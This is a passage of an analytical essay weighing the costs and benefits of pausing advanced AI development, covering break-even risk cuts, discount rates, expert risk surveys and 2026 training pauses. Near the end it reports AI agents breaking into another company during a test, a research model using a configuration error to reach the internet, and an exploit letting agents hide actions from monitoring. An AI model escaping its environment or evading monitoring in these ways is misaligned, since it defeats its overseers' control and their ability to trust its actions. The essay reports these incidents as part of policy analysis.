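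The case for heavy spending is still good for people who think the risk is higher. At a 5% risk, the best level of spending in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The case is also better if the first projects achieve more than he assumes. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about 1.4% of one year's American GDP and cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's main version, the same money would cut it by 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. There is little evidence for either figure, but early spending in a neglected field tends to go to the best opportunities.

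### Why opponents of a pause can support safety spending

Safety spending is much easier to justify than delay because people lose less from it. If AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would expose the average person to an extra 0.76% chance of dying, a loss equivalent to $76,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Spending 1% of GDP on safety for ten years would cost that person about $8,500. To be worthwhile, a year's delay must therefore reduce risk by about 0.76 percentage points, while the spending needs to reduce it by only about 0.085. Someone who thinks a pause would save too few lives to justify it can consistently support a safety programme that costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

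A bigger safety budget can replace a delay only if researchers can use the money to make AI safer without more time. It won't if they need years of experience with each generation of AI before they understand the next.

The same problem affects one of Shulman and Thornley's main claims, that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. They argue that the best precautions already pass a cost-benefit test and that each precaution reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of spread, which would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. But if better monitoring had already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen causes a catastrophe, safer laboratories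 would cut the total by only a quarter of a point. The argument is plausible for vaccines and monitoring, but a long pause in AI development might be both the costliest precaution and the most effective. If so, a policy that rejected a pause would leave much more risk than a longtermist would accept.

### How much risk a year of delay must remove

In May 2025, several people tried to settle how much delay a given reduction in extinction risk is worth. Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, had argued that most people in the AI debate are on the same side because "we all benefit from not being dead". Adam Kaufman commented that people who agree on the facts can still want different things, since some would happily take a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of safe superintelligence, while others wouldn't accept a 10% chance of extinction for a 90% chance of utopia.

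Another commenter, Logan Riggs, proposed the break-even rule for people now alive, but with the yearly death rate rounded up to 1%. A year's delay is then worth it only if it cuts extinction risk by more than one percentage point. He added that someone who cares mostly about her young children should accept a year's delay for a cut of 0.1 points, or even 0.02, since young children rarely die. Michael Dickens objected that the rule gives no weight to people not yet born. Riggs agreed, and said valuing them would drastically lower the cut needed to justify a year's delay.

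Ryan Greenblatt thought the common-sense figure was closer to 0.1 points than to 1, because people care more about their children and about humanity having a future than about defeating ageing. By a future, he meant that people's children could grow up and live normal lives, and that this would continue for at least several generations. Habryka thought society would set the figure at about 0.01 points, and said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner.

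Greenblatt's own figure was also 0.1, but because he worried that a war or pandemic during a long delay might leave less careful people in control of AI. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, he would accept a year's delay for a cut of 0.002 points. Habryka had overlooked Greenblatt's worry about war and pandemics, and agreed that 0.1 made sense once Greenblatt explained it.

The table shows what each rate implies if AI would have prevented every death during a delay and each death counts in full. The last column uses Jones's value for each later generation, which is twice that of the remaining lives of people today. The calculations are simple arithmetic and don't come from the discussion.

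| Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay | Who proposed it | Humanity's survival, compared with the lives of people now alive | Later generations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Riggs, for living people only | about the same | none |
| 0.25 points | nobody; shown for comparison | 3 times as valuable | 1 |
| 0.1 points | Greenblatt, for common sense | 8 times | about 3 |
| 0.01 points | Habryka, for society | 76 times | nearly 40 |
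| 0.002 points | Greenblatt, for himself, if deaths are the only cost | 380 times | about 190 |

Greenblatt's figure for common sense fits his description of it fairly well, since most people's personal concern reaches roughly three generations ahead. Habryka's figure implies concern for people about a thousand years from now, if deaths in old age count as much as any others. But Greenblatt believes most people don't regard death as especially bad after a reasonably long and healthy life. That view would lower the figure even for someone who gave later generations little weight.

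### What people's spending shows

Barnett thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1 point and cited behaviour as evidence. In the discussion of Grace's post, he pointed out that societies spend vastly more on health care and medical research than on preventing catastrophes. He also cited low savings (as he did in the debate over AI successors), high government debt and falling birth rates.

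Greenblatt answered that, by the same method, one would conclude that people hardly mind dying of old age, because society spends even less on stopping ageing than on preventing catastrophes. He suggested starting from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and halving it to allow for people's concern for their children, which again gives roughly 0.1 percentage points. Barnett replied that much ordinary medical research helps older people, and that anti-smoking campaigns slow the damage of ageing even though they aren't described that way. He predicted that most people would pay a great deal for a treatment for ageing if it worked. Greenblatt partly accepted this.

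Another commenter, Jono, used the argument from spending against supporters of acceleration. People who fear they will die before advanced AI arrives could pay to have their bodies frozen in the hope of later revival, but few do. Barnett answered that he wants to save billions of people and can't persuade them all to sign up. He also wants to spare them the suffering of old age, which freezing wouldn't prevent.

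We can infer less about these values from spending than either side assumed. The earlier objection about personal savings applies to safety work too, because a person who does it bears much of the cost but gets only a tiny part of the benefit, as Shulman and Thornley point out. Health care is different because the patient gets most of the benefit.

Governments' choices are also hard to interpret. When Habryka doubted that any government would accept a 0.1% risk of extinction, Greenblatt mentioned nuclear weapons, a danger that governments could apparently reduce at some sacrifice but don't. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.38% a year, and they expect such a war to kill billions. That is a much larger risk than Habryka thought society would tolerate, though such a war would probably leave survivors. But no government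 chose this risk in return for faster medical progress, and each may believe that disarming alone would make its citizens less safe.

Greenblatt also guessed that ordinary people would refuse to launch AI at all if they expected it to kill between 5% and 20% of the population and waiting wouldn't make it safer. He was very unsure of the figure and thought it might be lower. It is far below the 97% at which launching stops being worthwhile in Bostrom's simplest model.

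Barnett and Greenblatt disagree about facts as well as values. Barnett put the chance that AI would directly cause human extinction within 30 years at about 4%. Greenblatt thought a well-timed two-year pause might halve the risk of a takeover. If such a pause halved Barnett's 4%, it would remove about one percentage point of risk per year of pause, which is roughly what Riggs's rule requires. Barnett opposed the pause mainly because he expected it to remove almost none of the risk.

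### Taking the bargain every year

Habryka objects to the 1% rule much as harsimony objects to Jones's cutoffs. He argues that a society that applied it consistently would probably be extinct within a century, and he is right if the society accepts a new 1% risk every year. Its chance of surviving n years is then 0.99^n, which is 90% after ten years, 50% after 69 and 37% after 100. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of surviving the century is 90%, and with 0.01% it is 99%.

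But the rule doesn't require a new gamble every year. If it only sets the date of a single launch, the total danger can't exceed the launch risk. Suppose each year of delay would cut the launch risk by 0.7 percentage points. Someone who refused ten such years would face a risk seven points higher than if she had waited, but only once. One participant in the argument with Habryka similarly said that people who want everyone now alive to live for a thousand years shouldn't keep gambling with extinction, and that once they have dealt with AI, they probably won't face many more such choices.

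A successful launch would also make the rule much stricter. If ageing ended and the death rate fell to the 0.07% a year that Bostrom assumes, getting the next technology a year sooner would justify only 0.07 percentage points of risk. A society that took that risk every year for a century would still have a 93% chance of survival. The compounding argument is much stronger if AI arrives as a long series of risky systems and medicine improves slowly, because the death rate would then stay near its present level and the rule would keep allowing nearly a percentage point of risk for each year gained.

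In that case, people with even a modest concern for their descendants have good reason to reject the 1% rule. Someone who values one later generation as Jones does would accept at most 0.25 points a year, which gives humanity a 22% chance of dying out within the century. At Greenblatt's 0.1 points, that chance is still about 10%, and his figure implies that people care about three generations, which is roughly a century.

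## Why the same discount rate can favour either side

The figures that Greenblatt and Habryka debated amount to counting a few generations, or a few dozen, in full. A discount rate instead reduces the weight of descendants gradually, by a little more for each year of distance. For somebody who counts the whole future, a high rate usually favours acceleration, because it gives less weight to the distant future that supporters of a pause want to protect. But the centuries of extra life that AI might bring to people now alive are also far off, so a high rate can make those people want to wait longer. And in one of Jones's models, a low rate makes the planner willing to take enormous risks.

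### The whole future at a positive rate

Binder's rule, under which humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to h/(h + r), gives a success the same value whether it comes early or late. With pure time preference, a success t years from now counts for only e^(−ρt) as much, so the quantity to maximise becomes

W = e^(−(h + ρ)t) × (1 − P)

The discount rate simply adds to the background hazard, and the launch threshold rises to

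P = (h + ρ)/(h + ρ + r)

If the hazard is 0.1% a year and launch risk falls by 10% a year, the launch risk at which waiting should end is 0.9% without discounting, 9.5% at a discount rate (ρ) of 1% and 23% at 3%. Starting from a launch risk of 50%, it takes 38 years to reach that threshold without discounting, 16 years at 1% and 7.5 years at 3%.

Discounting reduces the value that a catastrophe would destroy, and it increases the share of that value lost with each year of delay. A year's delay reduces the future's expected value by a thousandth without discounting and by about 3.1% at a 3% discount rate. Even at 3%, the first year of safety work is worthwhile because it raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. By the eighth year, the relative gain has fallen to about 3%, which no longer outweighs the loss from delay, so launching becomes the better choice.

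Raising the discount rate from zero to 1% shortens the wait by 22 years, while raising it from 1% to 3% shortens it by only another eight. Two people who both think of themselves as caring about the long run can therefore disagree by decades about how long to wait.

### People now alive at a positive rate

Bostrom adds pure time preference to his timing model by discounting each person's future years. For a launch after t years, the value of her remaining life is

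(1 − e^(−(m0 + ρ)t))/(m0 + ρ) + e^(−(m0 + ρ)t) × (1 − P)/(m1 + ρ)

At a discount rate (ρ) of 3%, the 1,400 years that a safe launch would bring are worth 32.6 undiscounted years. The 40 years she can expect without AI shrink much less, to 18.2. If her only options were to launch now or never, her risk cutoff would be 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%, compared with 97% without discounting.

The launch threshold falls too, from (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r) to

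P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r)

If life is equally good before and after the launch, a more impatient person should wait longer. Her impatience adds ρ(1 − P) to the drawback of waiting, because she dislikes postponing the years after the launch. It also adds ρ to the benefit, because she gives more weight to the year before the launch relative to everything that follows. The addition to the benefit is always larger, because the launch might fail, while she gets the year before it either way.

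With risk falling by 10% a year, a ρ of 3% lowers her threshold from 19% to 15%. If the risk starts at 50%, she waits 11.3 years instead of 9.4. The effect is much larger when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, she should launch at once without discounting, but at 3% she should wait 29 years. (One line in Bostrom's derivation has the wrong sign in an exponent, though his final formula for the launch date is correct.)

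The table compares the two views, assuming that risk falls by 10% a year. The whole-future rows also assume a background hazard of 0.1%. All the figures are recalculated from the formulas.

| Who counts | ρ | Launch threshold | Wait if p0 = 50% | Wait if p0 = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole future | 0 | 0.9% | 38 years | 22 years |
| The whole future | 1% | 9.5% | 16 years | about 6 months |
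| The whole future | 3% | 23% | 7.5 years | none |
| People now alive | 0 | 19% | 9.4 years | none |
| People now alive | 3% | 15% | 11.3 years | none |
| People now alive, life twice as good after launch | 3% | 25% | 6.7 years | none |

At a starting risk of 10%, the discount rate changes the advice only for someone who counts the whole future. For someone who counts only people alive today, launching at once is best in all three rows. With equal quality of life, that person would need a discount rate (ρ) above 11% a year for waiting to be worthwhile.

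### How much better life must be for impatience to favour speed

The last row of the table shows discounting working in the other direction. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, a ρ of 3% cuts the wait for living people to 6.7 years, from 9.2 without discounting. Bostrom points out this reversal and says that it happens when the difference in quality is large enough. He doesn't say how large, but the answer follows from his formula for the threshold, which with a quality ratio of q1/q0 is

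P = [m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ) × q0/q1]/(m0 + ρ + r)

Differentiating this with respect to ρ shows that the threshold rises with the discount rate if

q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

and falls if the ratio is lower. The turning point doesn't depend on ρ itself. When risk falls by 10% a year, it is about 1.23, so life after the launch has to be at least 23% better for impatience to favour speed. When risk falls by 1% a year, life has to be about 3.4 times as good.

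A very impatient person compares the coming year with and without a launch. She favours launching if the quality of life afterwards, multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch, is higher than the quality of life now. With fast safety progress, she would launch at a risk of about 19%, and life afterwards would have to be 1.23 times as good as now to make up for that risk. With slow progress, waiting achieves so little that she would launch at a risk of about 71%, and life would have to be 3.4 times as good.

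The same discount rate can favour speed or delay. If life would be twice as good after launch, a higher discount rate (ρ) favours speed when safety improves by more than about 2.4% a year, and delay when it improves more slowly. For example, if launch risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, raising ρ from zero to 3% lengthens the wait from 13 years to 27. If life would instead be ten times as good, the same change shortens the wait from nearly 12 years to less than three months.

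The whole-future rows in the earlier table also assume that life before the launch is worth almost nothing compared with what follows. That suits a future of settled galaxies but not a modest improvement on Earth. A person alive today can enjoy at most a tiny part of a galactic future, so comparing 7.5 years for the whole future with 11.3 for living people is misleading. The next table uses the same improvement in the value of a year for both views. It again starts from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, and it assumes that a safe launch ends the background hazard.

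| Value of a year after launch, compared with now | Whole future, ρ = 0 | Whole future, ρ = 3% | Living people, ρ = 0 | Living people, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 38 years | 40 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 1.23 times | 38 years | 22 years | 9.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 2 times | 38 years | 14 years | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 times | 38 years | 8.4 years | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |
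| No limit | 38 years | 7.5 years | 9.1 years | 3.6 years |

Other things being equal, someone who counts only living people always launches earlier than someone who counts the whole future, because living people are far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct. The whole-future view also has a turning point, calculated with h in place of the difference in death rates, but it is only about 1.01. So for almost any improvement worth launching for, impatience makes someone who counts the whole future launch sooner.

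In the bottom row, even an unlimited improvement doesn't justify an immediate launch. Bostrom explains that once life after the launch is good enough, the years before it hardly matter, and the aim is to get there alive. The threshold for living people then approaches (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), or 34% at a ρ of 3%. At a starting risk of 50%, they should still wait 3.6 years.

How good life could become depends partly on the curvature of utility in consumption. At the value of 2 that Jones often uses, unlimited wealth would raise the average American's well-being from 6 to 7, a ratio of 1.17, which is just below the turning point of 1.23. The turning point falls to about 1.07 if the death rate is a constant 0.76% a year instead of 2.5%. For most of the world's people, who have much less than the average American, wealth alone could bring a ratio well above either turning point.

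If medicine had already ended ageing, discounting the future would become one of the main reasons to launch advanced AI at all. Bostrom considers a drop in the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch, and notes that launching could still be right even if people stopped dying, as long as life would get much better, people discounted the future and safety kept improving. In his simple timing model, if the death rate is the same before and after launch, life afterwards is twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, the best wait is 47 years at a discount rate (ρ) of zero, 19 years at 1.5% and 14 years at 3%. If life were no better after launch either, there would be no reason to launch.

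### Why patience makes Jones's planner reckless

In Jones's second model, the planner chooses between launching now and never launching. The effective discount rate is pure time preference minus the birth rate, and Jones first sets it at 1%, then lowers it to −0.45%. A negative rate means new births add to the future's value faster than time preference reduces it. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept in exchange for infinite consumption.

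| Curvature (γ) | Same death rate, effective rate 1% | Same death rate, effective rate −0.45% | Death rate halved, effective rate 1% | Death rate halved, effective rate −0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 93% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 27% | 91% |

If AI brings only wealth, a lower discount rate makes the planner more cautious. With γ at 2 and an effective rate of −0.45%, the future is worth 1,234 per person now alive if there is no AI, and 1,273 if AI makes consumption infinite. The difference is only 39 because ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people close to the ceiling on well-being. As the discount rate falls, the difference can't exceed 50, or about eight years of life at today's American standard, but the value that extinction would destroy keeps growing, so the acceptable risk approaches zero.

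The result is very different if AI halves the death rate. Without AI, adding the 1% death rate to the effective rate of −0.45% gives a discount rate of 0.55%. With AI, the death rate is 0.5%, so the discount rate is 0.05%. A future at the ceiling of 7 is then worth 7/0.0005, or 14,000. The future without AI is worth 1,234, only 9% as much, so the planner would accept a 91% chance of extinction for the future with AI. If the effective rate fell to −0.5%, the future with AI would be infinitely valuable, and the planner would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty.

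Most of that 14,000 comes from people who would be born far in the future. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a death rate half a percentage point lower makes the population grow half a point faster forever, though no planet could support such growth indefinitely. After about 1,400 years, there would be roughly a thousand times as many people as without AI, and half of the future's value would come after that date.

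The planner's total is the same whether one person lives for 200 years or two people live for 100 years each. If families had fewer children as lives got longer, and the population grew no faster than before, the medical gains would add nothing to the total and the cutoff for γ = 2 would return to 3.1%. The 91% figure therefore reflects population growth more than the value of a longer life to the person who lives it.

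Jones anticipates this objection and gives another example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan, the population would eventually double and then stay constant, and the planner would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. He concludes that the fixed birth rate isn't important.

He is right about the direction of the effect but not about its size. If lifespans in this example rise from 100 years to 200 and consumption stays the same, the cutoff is 24% at a discount rate of 3%, 39% at 1% and 50% at zero. A patient planner does accept more risk for longer lives, even when births are fixed, but the cutoff stops at 50% because the population doubles only once.

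A continuing risk of extinction would also limit the value of endless population growth. *The Paradox of Doom* shows that, without pure time preference, the future's expected value is finite only if extinction risk outweighs population growth. In Jones's example, an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, both with and without AI, would lower the 91% cutoff to about 78%.

Treating the choice as now or never has an even larger effect. If the planner with a 91% cutoff could wait while launch risk fell by 10% a year, the cutoff would drop to about 4.6%. Starting from a 90% risk, the planner should wait some 28 years. The future with AI is so valuable that reaching it safely is worth a great deal of trouble, and a year's delay loses only about 0.55% of that value. In the example with fixed births, no discounting and no other dangers, the planner should wait until safety research can do nothing more.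 Low discounting combined with longer lives therefore justifies taking a large risk if the alternative is never having AI, but it doesn't justify rushing.

### The rates that experts choose

Economists mostly choose low rates of pure time preference, though they disagree a great deal. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked economists who had published on discounting what rates a government should use for projects with effects more than a century ahead. Among the 180 who gave a figure for pure time preference, zero was the most common answer, and 38% chose 0.1% or less. The median was 0.5%, but a few high answers, up to 8%, raised the mean to 1.1%.

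In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) later asked philosophers the same questions and found a median of 0.075%. But only 14 of the 46 philosophers they had identified as experts gave a figure, and some of those 14 chose high rates. Many philosophers were reluctant to reduce the question to a number.

The next table applies these rates to the whole-future model, again with a background hazard of 0.1% and launch risk falling by 10% a year. The waits come from the formula, since the surveys were not about AI.

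| Pure time preference | Who chose it | Launch threshold | Wait if p0 = 50% | Wait if p0 = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Economists' most common answer | 0.9% | 38 years | 22 years |
| 0.075% | Philosophers' median | 1.6% | 32 years | 17 years |
| 0.5% | Economists' median | 5.4% | 21 years | 6 years |
| 1.1% | Economists' mean | 10.2% | 15 years | none |
| 8% | Economists' highest answer | 43% | 16 months | none |

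Experts thus disagree about ρ enough to change the advice completely for somebody who counts the whole future. Their disagreement matters much less for living people whose quality of life is the same before and after the launch. Over the same range of rates, and with a starting risk of 50%, these people's best wait rises only from 9.4 years to about 14. The surveys are also a poorer guide for them, because the experts were asked how a society should treat later generations, not how much a person should care about her own distant future.

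Economists and philosophers nearly agree on the overall discount rate, which allows for growth in wealth as well as pure time preference. The median was 2% among economists and 2.4% among philosophers, and Drupp and colleagues found that more than three quarters of economists considered 2% acceptable. But somebody who used 2% as the rate of pure time preference would wait about 10 years from a starting risk of 50%, half as long as somebody who used the economists' median for that rate, 0.5%.

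Economists also adjust the overall rate for risk. In *The discounting premium puzzle*, another survey, three quarters of them recommended different rates for different public projects, and on average they discounted railways more than hospitals. These differences reflect judgments about how risky each project's benefits are rather than impatience.

The main argument for a zero rate is impartiality. Economists such as Arthur Pigou and Frank Ramsey thought that each generation's well-being should count equally, and one philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues wrote that time "has no moral significance in itself". On the other side, another philosopher thought it permissible, and often required, to give more weight to people who are nearer and dearer to us. This is a good reason to favour one's grandchildren over strangers in the year 3000, but hardly a reason to favour people in the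 year 3000 over people in the year 4000, as a constant rate does. An economist wanted to defer to people's own preferences, which are often impatient. That argument is stronger when people decide about their own lives than when they decide for others who can't object. A zero rate can also require extreme sacrifices of the kind Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject.

Some experts chose a positive rate because humanity might not survive. One economist suggested about 0.2% to account for catastrophic risk. The launch models already include this risk as the background hazard, so anyone who takes 0.5% from the economists' survey and adds a hazard of 0.1% may be counting that risk twice. The waits in the table would then be somewhat too short.

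### Averaging patient and impatient people

A government that wanted to respect everyone's view could average either people's discount rates or the weights they put on future lives, but the two methods give very different answers. Suppose that half the population doesn't discount at all and the other half discounts at 3%. At the average rate of 1.5%, a life 100 years away counts for 22% of a life now, and one 1,000 years away counts for almost nothing. If the government averages the weights instead, a life 100 years away counts for 52% and one 1,000 years away for 50%, because the half that doesn't discount still gives each of them full weight.

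*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) uses the second method for climate policy and describes the result as a dictatorship of the patient in the very long run. The paper replaces an earlier survey of 2,160 economists with data on the preferences of almost 80,000 people in 76 countries, on the grounds that economists aren't representative. For someone who counts the whole future, averaging the weights favours a much longer wait than averaging the rates, because nearly all the distant future's value would come from the group's patient members.

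This method also applies a lower discount rate to the distant future than to the near future. A society might therefore approve a launch scheduled for 20 years from now, when both dates it is comparing are distant, but change its mind once the launch is near and the higher rate applies.

### Putting off the launch forever

Bostrom describes a more extreme version of this problem under hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. In the models so far, they discount each further year by the same proportion. His example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but stops at the edge of the cold water. A constant rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain her hesitation, which would be absurd for any other decision.

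Something similar could happen with AI. People might sincerely plan to launch in ten years because the danger seems remote from now. When the date arrived, the chance of dying that day would seem much more important than the years they stood to gain, so they would postpone the launch. If they did the same at each new date, a pause meant to be temporary would never end.

But in a model that counts only years of life, people would have to be extremely short-sighted to keep postponing. Suppose safety research can't reduce launch risk below 10%. If a person postpones for a year, the launch can't kill her that year, but she faces a 2.5% chance of dying of other causes and missing what follows the launch. If she doesn't otherwise discount, she would keep postponing only if she valued each later year at less than about 1/300 of the present one. If she also discounted later years at 3%, the threshold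 would be about 1/7. Real people may hesitate more than this, since fear of a sudden catastrophe isn't only about lost years.

Bostrom adds that a pause could go on indefinitely even if each person were consistent. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, and others with the same preference would replace them before the wait ended. In the clearest case, a committee of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries would have almost no reason to hurry because their death rate is so low. If the launch offered only longer life and new 20-year-olds kept replacing them, the committee would never launch. Real governments consist mostly of much older people, so this is less likely in practice.

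Competition makes both kinds of postponement harder, because a rival may launch first if a developer keeps delaying. Bostrom therefore worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body free to set the launch date. Such an international body would also be best placed to make a pause work.

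## The facts the verdict depends on: risk, safety progress and the speed of medical gains

A pause does more good than harm only if launching advanced AI carries a substantial risk and that risk falls during the pause. The harm depends on how many lives advanced AI would save, and how soon. Nobody can measure any of this directly, so the evidence comes from expert surveys, a few short training pauses in 2026 and the early record of AI in medicine.

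### What experts think the risk is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It appears to be the source of the median estimates of 5% and 10% that Jones cites. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The median was 5% when the question was about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but 10% when it was about people's failure to control AI causing the same thing. The second event can't be more likely, since it is only one way for the first to happen, so many of the answers were probably rough impressions.

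In a newer survey, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The experts considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

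| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These medians hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

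Neither survey measures launch risk as it is defined in the timing models. The 2026 figures are for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is more likely than one that kills everyone. That makes them too high in one respect, but they are also too low in another because they leave out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

A bigger problem is that the models use the risk of deploying advanced AI today, while people answering a survey presumably allow for the safety work they expect before deployment. Suppose someone expects deployment in ten years and thinks the risk will fall by a tenth each year until then. A survey answer of 5% would then imply a risk of about 14% if AI were deployed today, and an answer of 10% would imply about 29%.

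The next table shows the waiting times that several of the earlier models imply at different starting risks, again with risk falling by 10% a year. Jones's planner has a γ of 2 and expects AI to halve the death rate and raise growth to 10%.

| Who decides | Wait if p0 = 5% | Wait if p0 = 20% | Wait if p0 = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the whole future, no discounting | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years |
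| Jones's planner | none | 13 years | 22 years |
| Counts people now alive, death rate rising from 0.76% | none | 8 years | 15 years |
| Counts people now alive, constant 2.5% death rate | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Counts the whole future, discounted at 3% | none | none | 7.5 years |

If launching today carries a 50% risk, everyone in the table should wait, whatever their values, but at 5% only the person who counts the whole future without discounting should. Most of the advice changes between 5% and 20%, where many survey answers fall once they are converted into the risk of a launch today. At 14%, Jones's planner would wait ten years, and people now alive would wait about six, assuming the rising death rate. A reader who used the researchers' 5% in these models without converting it would advise both to launch at once.

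### How fast waiting makes AI safer

Estimates of safety progress are rougher still. Greenblatt guesses that a well-timed two-year pause might halve the risk of a takeover, which implies that the risk would fall by about 29% a year. Amodei gives no figure in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he would also use the time to run the laboratories more carefully, test models more thoroughly and study what happens inside them.

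Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal. That supports Bostrom's view that a pause is most useful late, once there is a dangerous system to study.

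In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build the technology, and that the right choices can make it very small. The timing models partly allow for this, since their risk falls as people wait. But the simpler ones assume that each year of waiting reduces the risk by the same proportion. Bostrom's two-phase version lets the rate vary but still sets the rates in advance, regardless of what developers do with the time.

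Others doubt that care and a little extra time would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

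AI may speed up safety research. An Anthropic study published in August 2026 is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. But researchers can only count the failures they know how to detect. A system that no longer fails in any known way might still fail in a new one, so fixing known failures doesn't establish that the risk of catastrophe falls each year.

The rate at which risk falls matters a great deal, and it affects people now alive differently from someone who counts the whole future without discounting. If risk falls by 29% a year, as Greenblatt estimates, people now alive with a constant 2.5% death rate should wait about 15 months from a starting risk of 10%. With a 10% yearly fall, they should launch at once. If risk falls by only 2% a year, they shouldn't wait at all, even from a starting risk of 50%. In that same case, someone who counts the whole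 future without discounting should wait about 117 years. Pessimism about safety research therefore supports a long pause mainly for people who care about later generations or who put the starting risk well above 50%.

The 2026 survey gives an indirect check on these guesses. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 eight percentage points lower with slow progress than with rapid progress. If a pause turned rapid progress into slow progress and delayed advanced AI by ten years, it would lower the risk by 0.8 points per year of delay, close to the 0.76 points that would justify the delay for people now alive. This comparison is only suggestive, because the forecasters weren't estimating the effect of a pause and a world with slow progress might differ in other ways. Many of the deaths would also come from disasters that most people survived. Still, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters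 agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was moving resources to safety. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that the pause in deployment-focused training lasted two weeks and that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

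The second pause came in late September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed about a week later, on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still connected models to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, and OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access. It expects to need further pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

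As a precaution, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first major stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, who announced the delay on 30 November, said no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models' capabilities to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

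OpenAI's experience suggests that even a week can bring real security improvements when capable AI helps look for weaknesses, much as Bostrom predicted with his safety windfall. It also suggests the starting risk was higher than people had thought. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

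These pauses also delay advanced AI by much less than their own length, because other research continues. Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the effect of Anthropic's delay and of the "waiting periods" Amodei proposes, during which developers may not use a new model to improve its successors. The last column is calculated from the 0.76% yearly death rate and assumes that AI would have prevented every death.

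| Measure | Median delay to highly capable AI | Cut in extinction risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days | about 0.005 points |
| Waiting period of 14 days for each new model | 4 weeks | 0.06 points |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months | 0.2–0.3 points |

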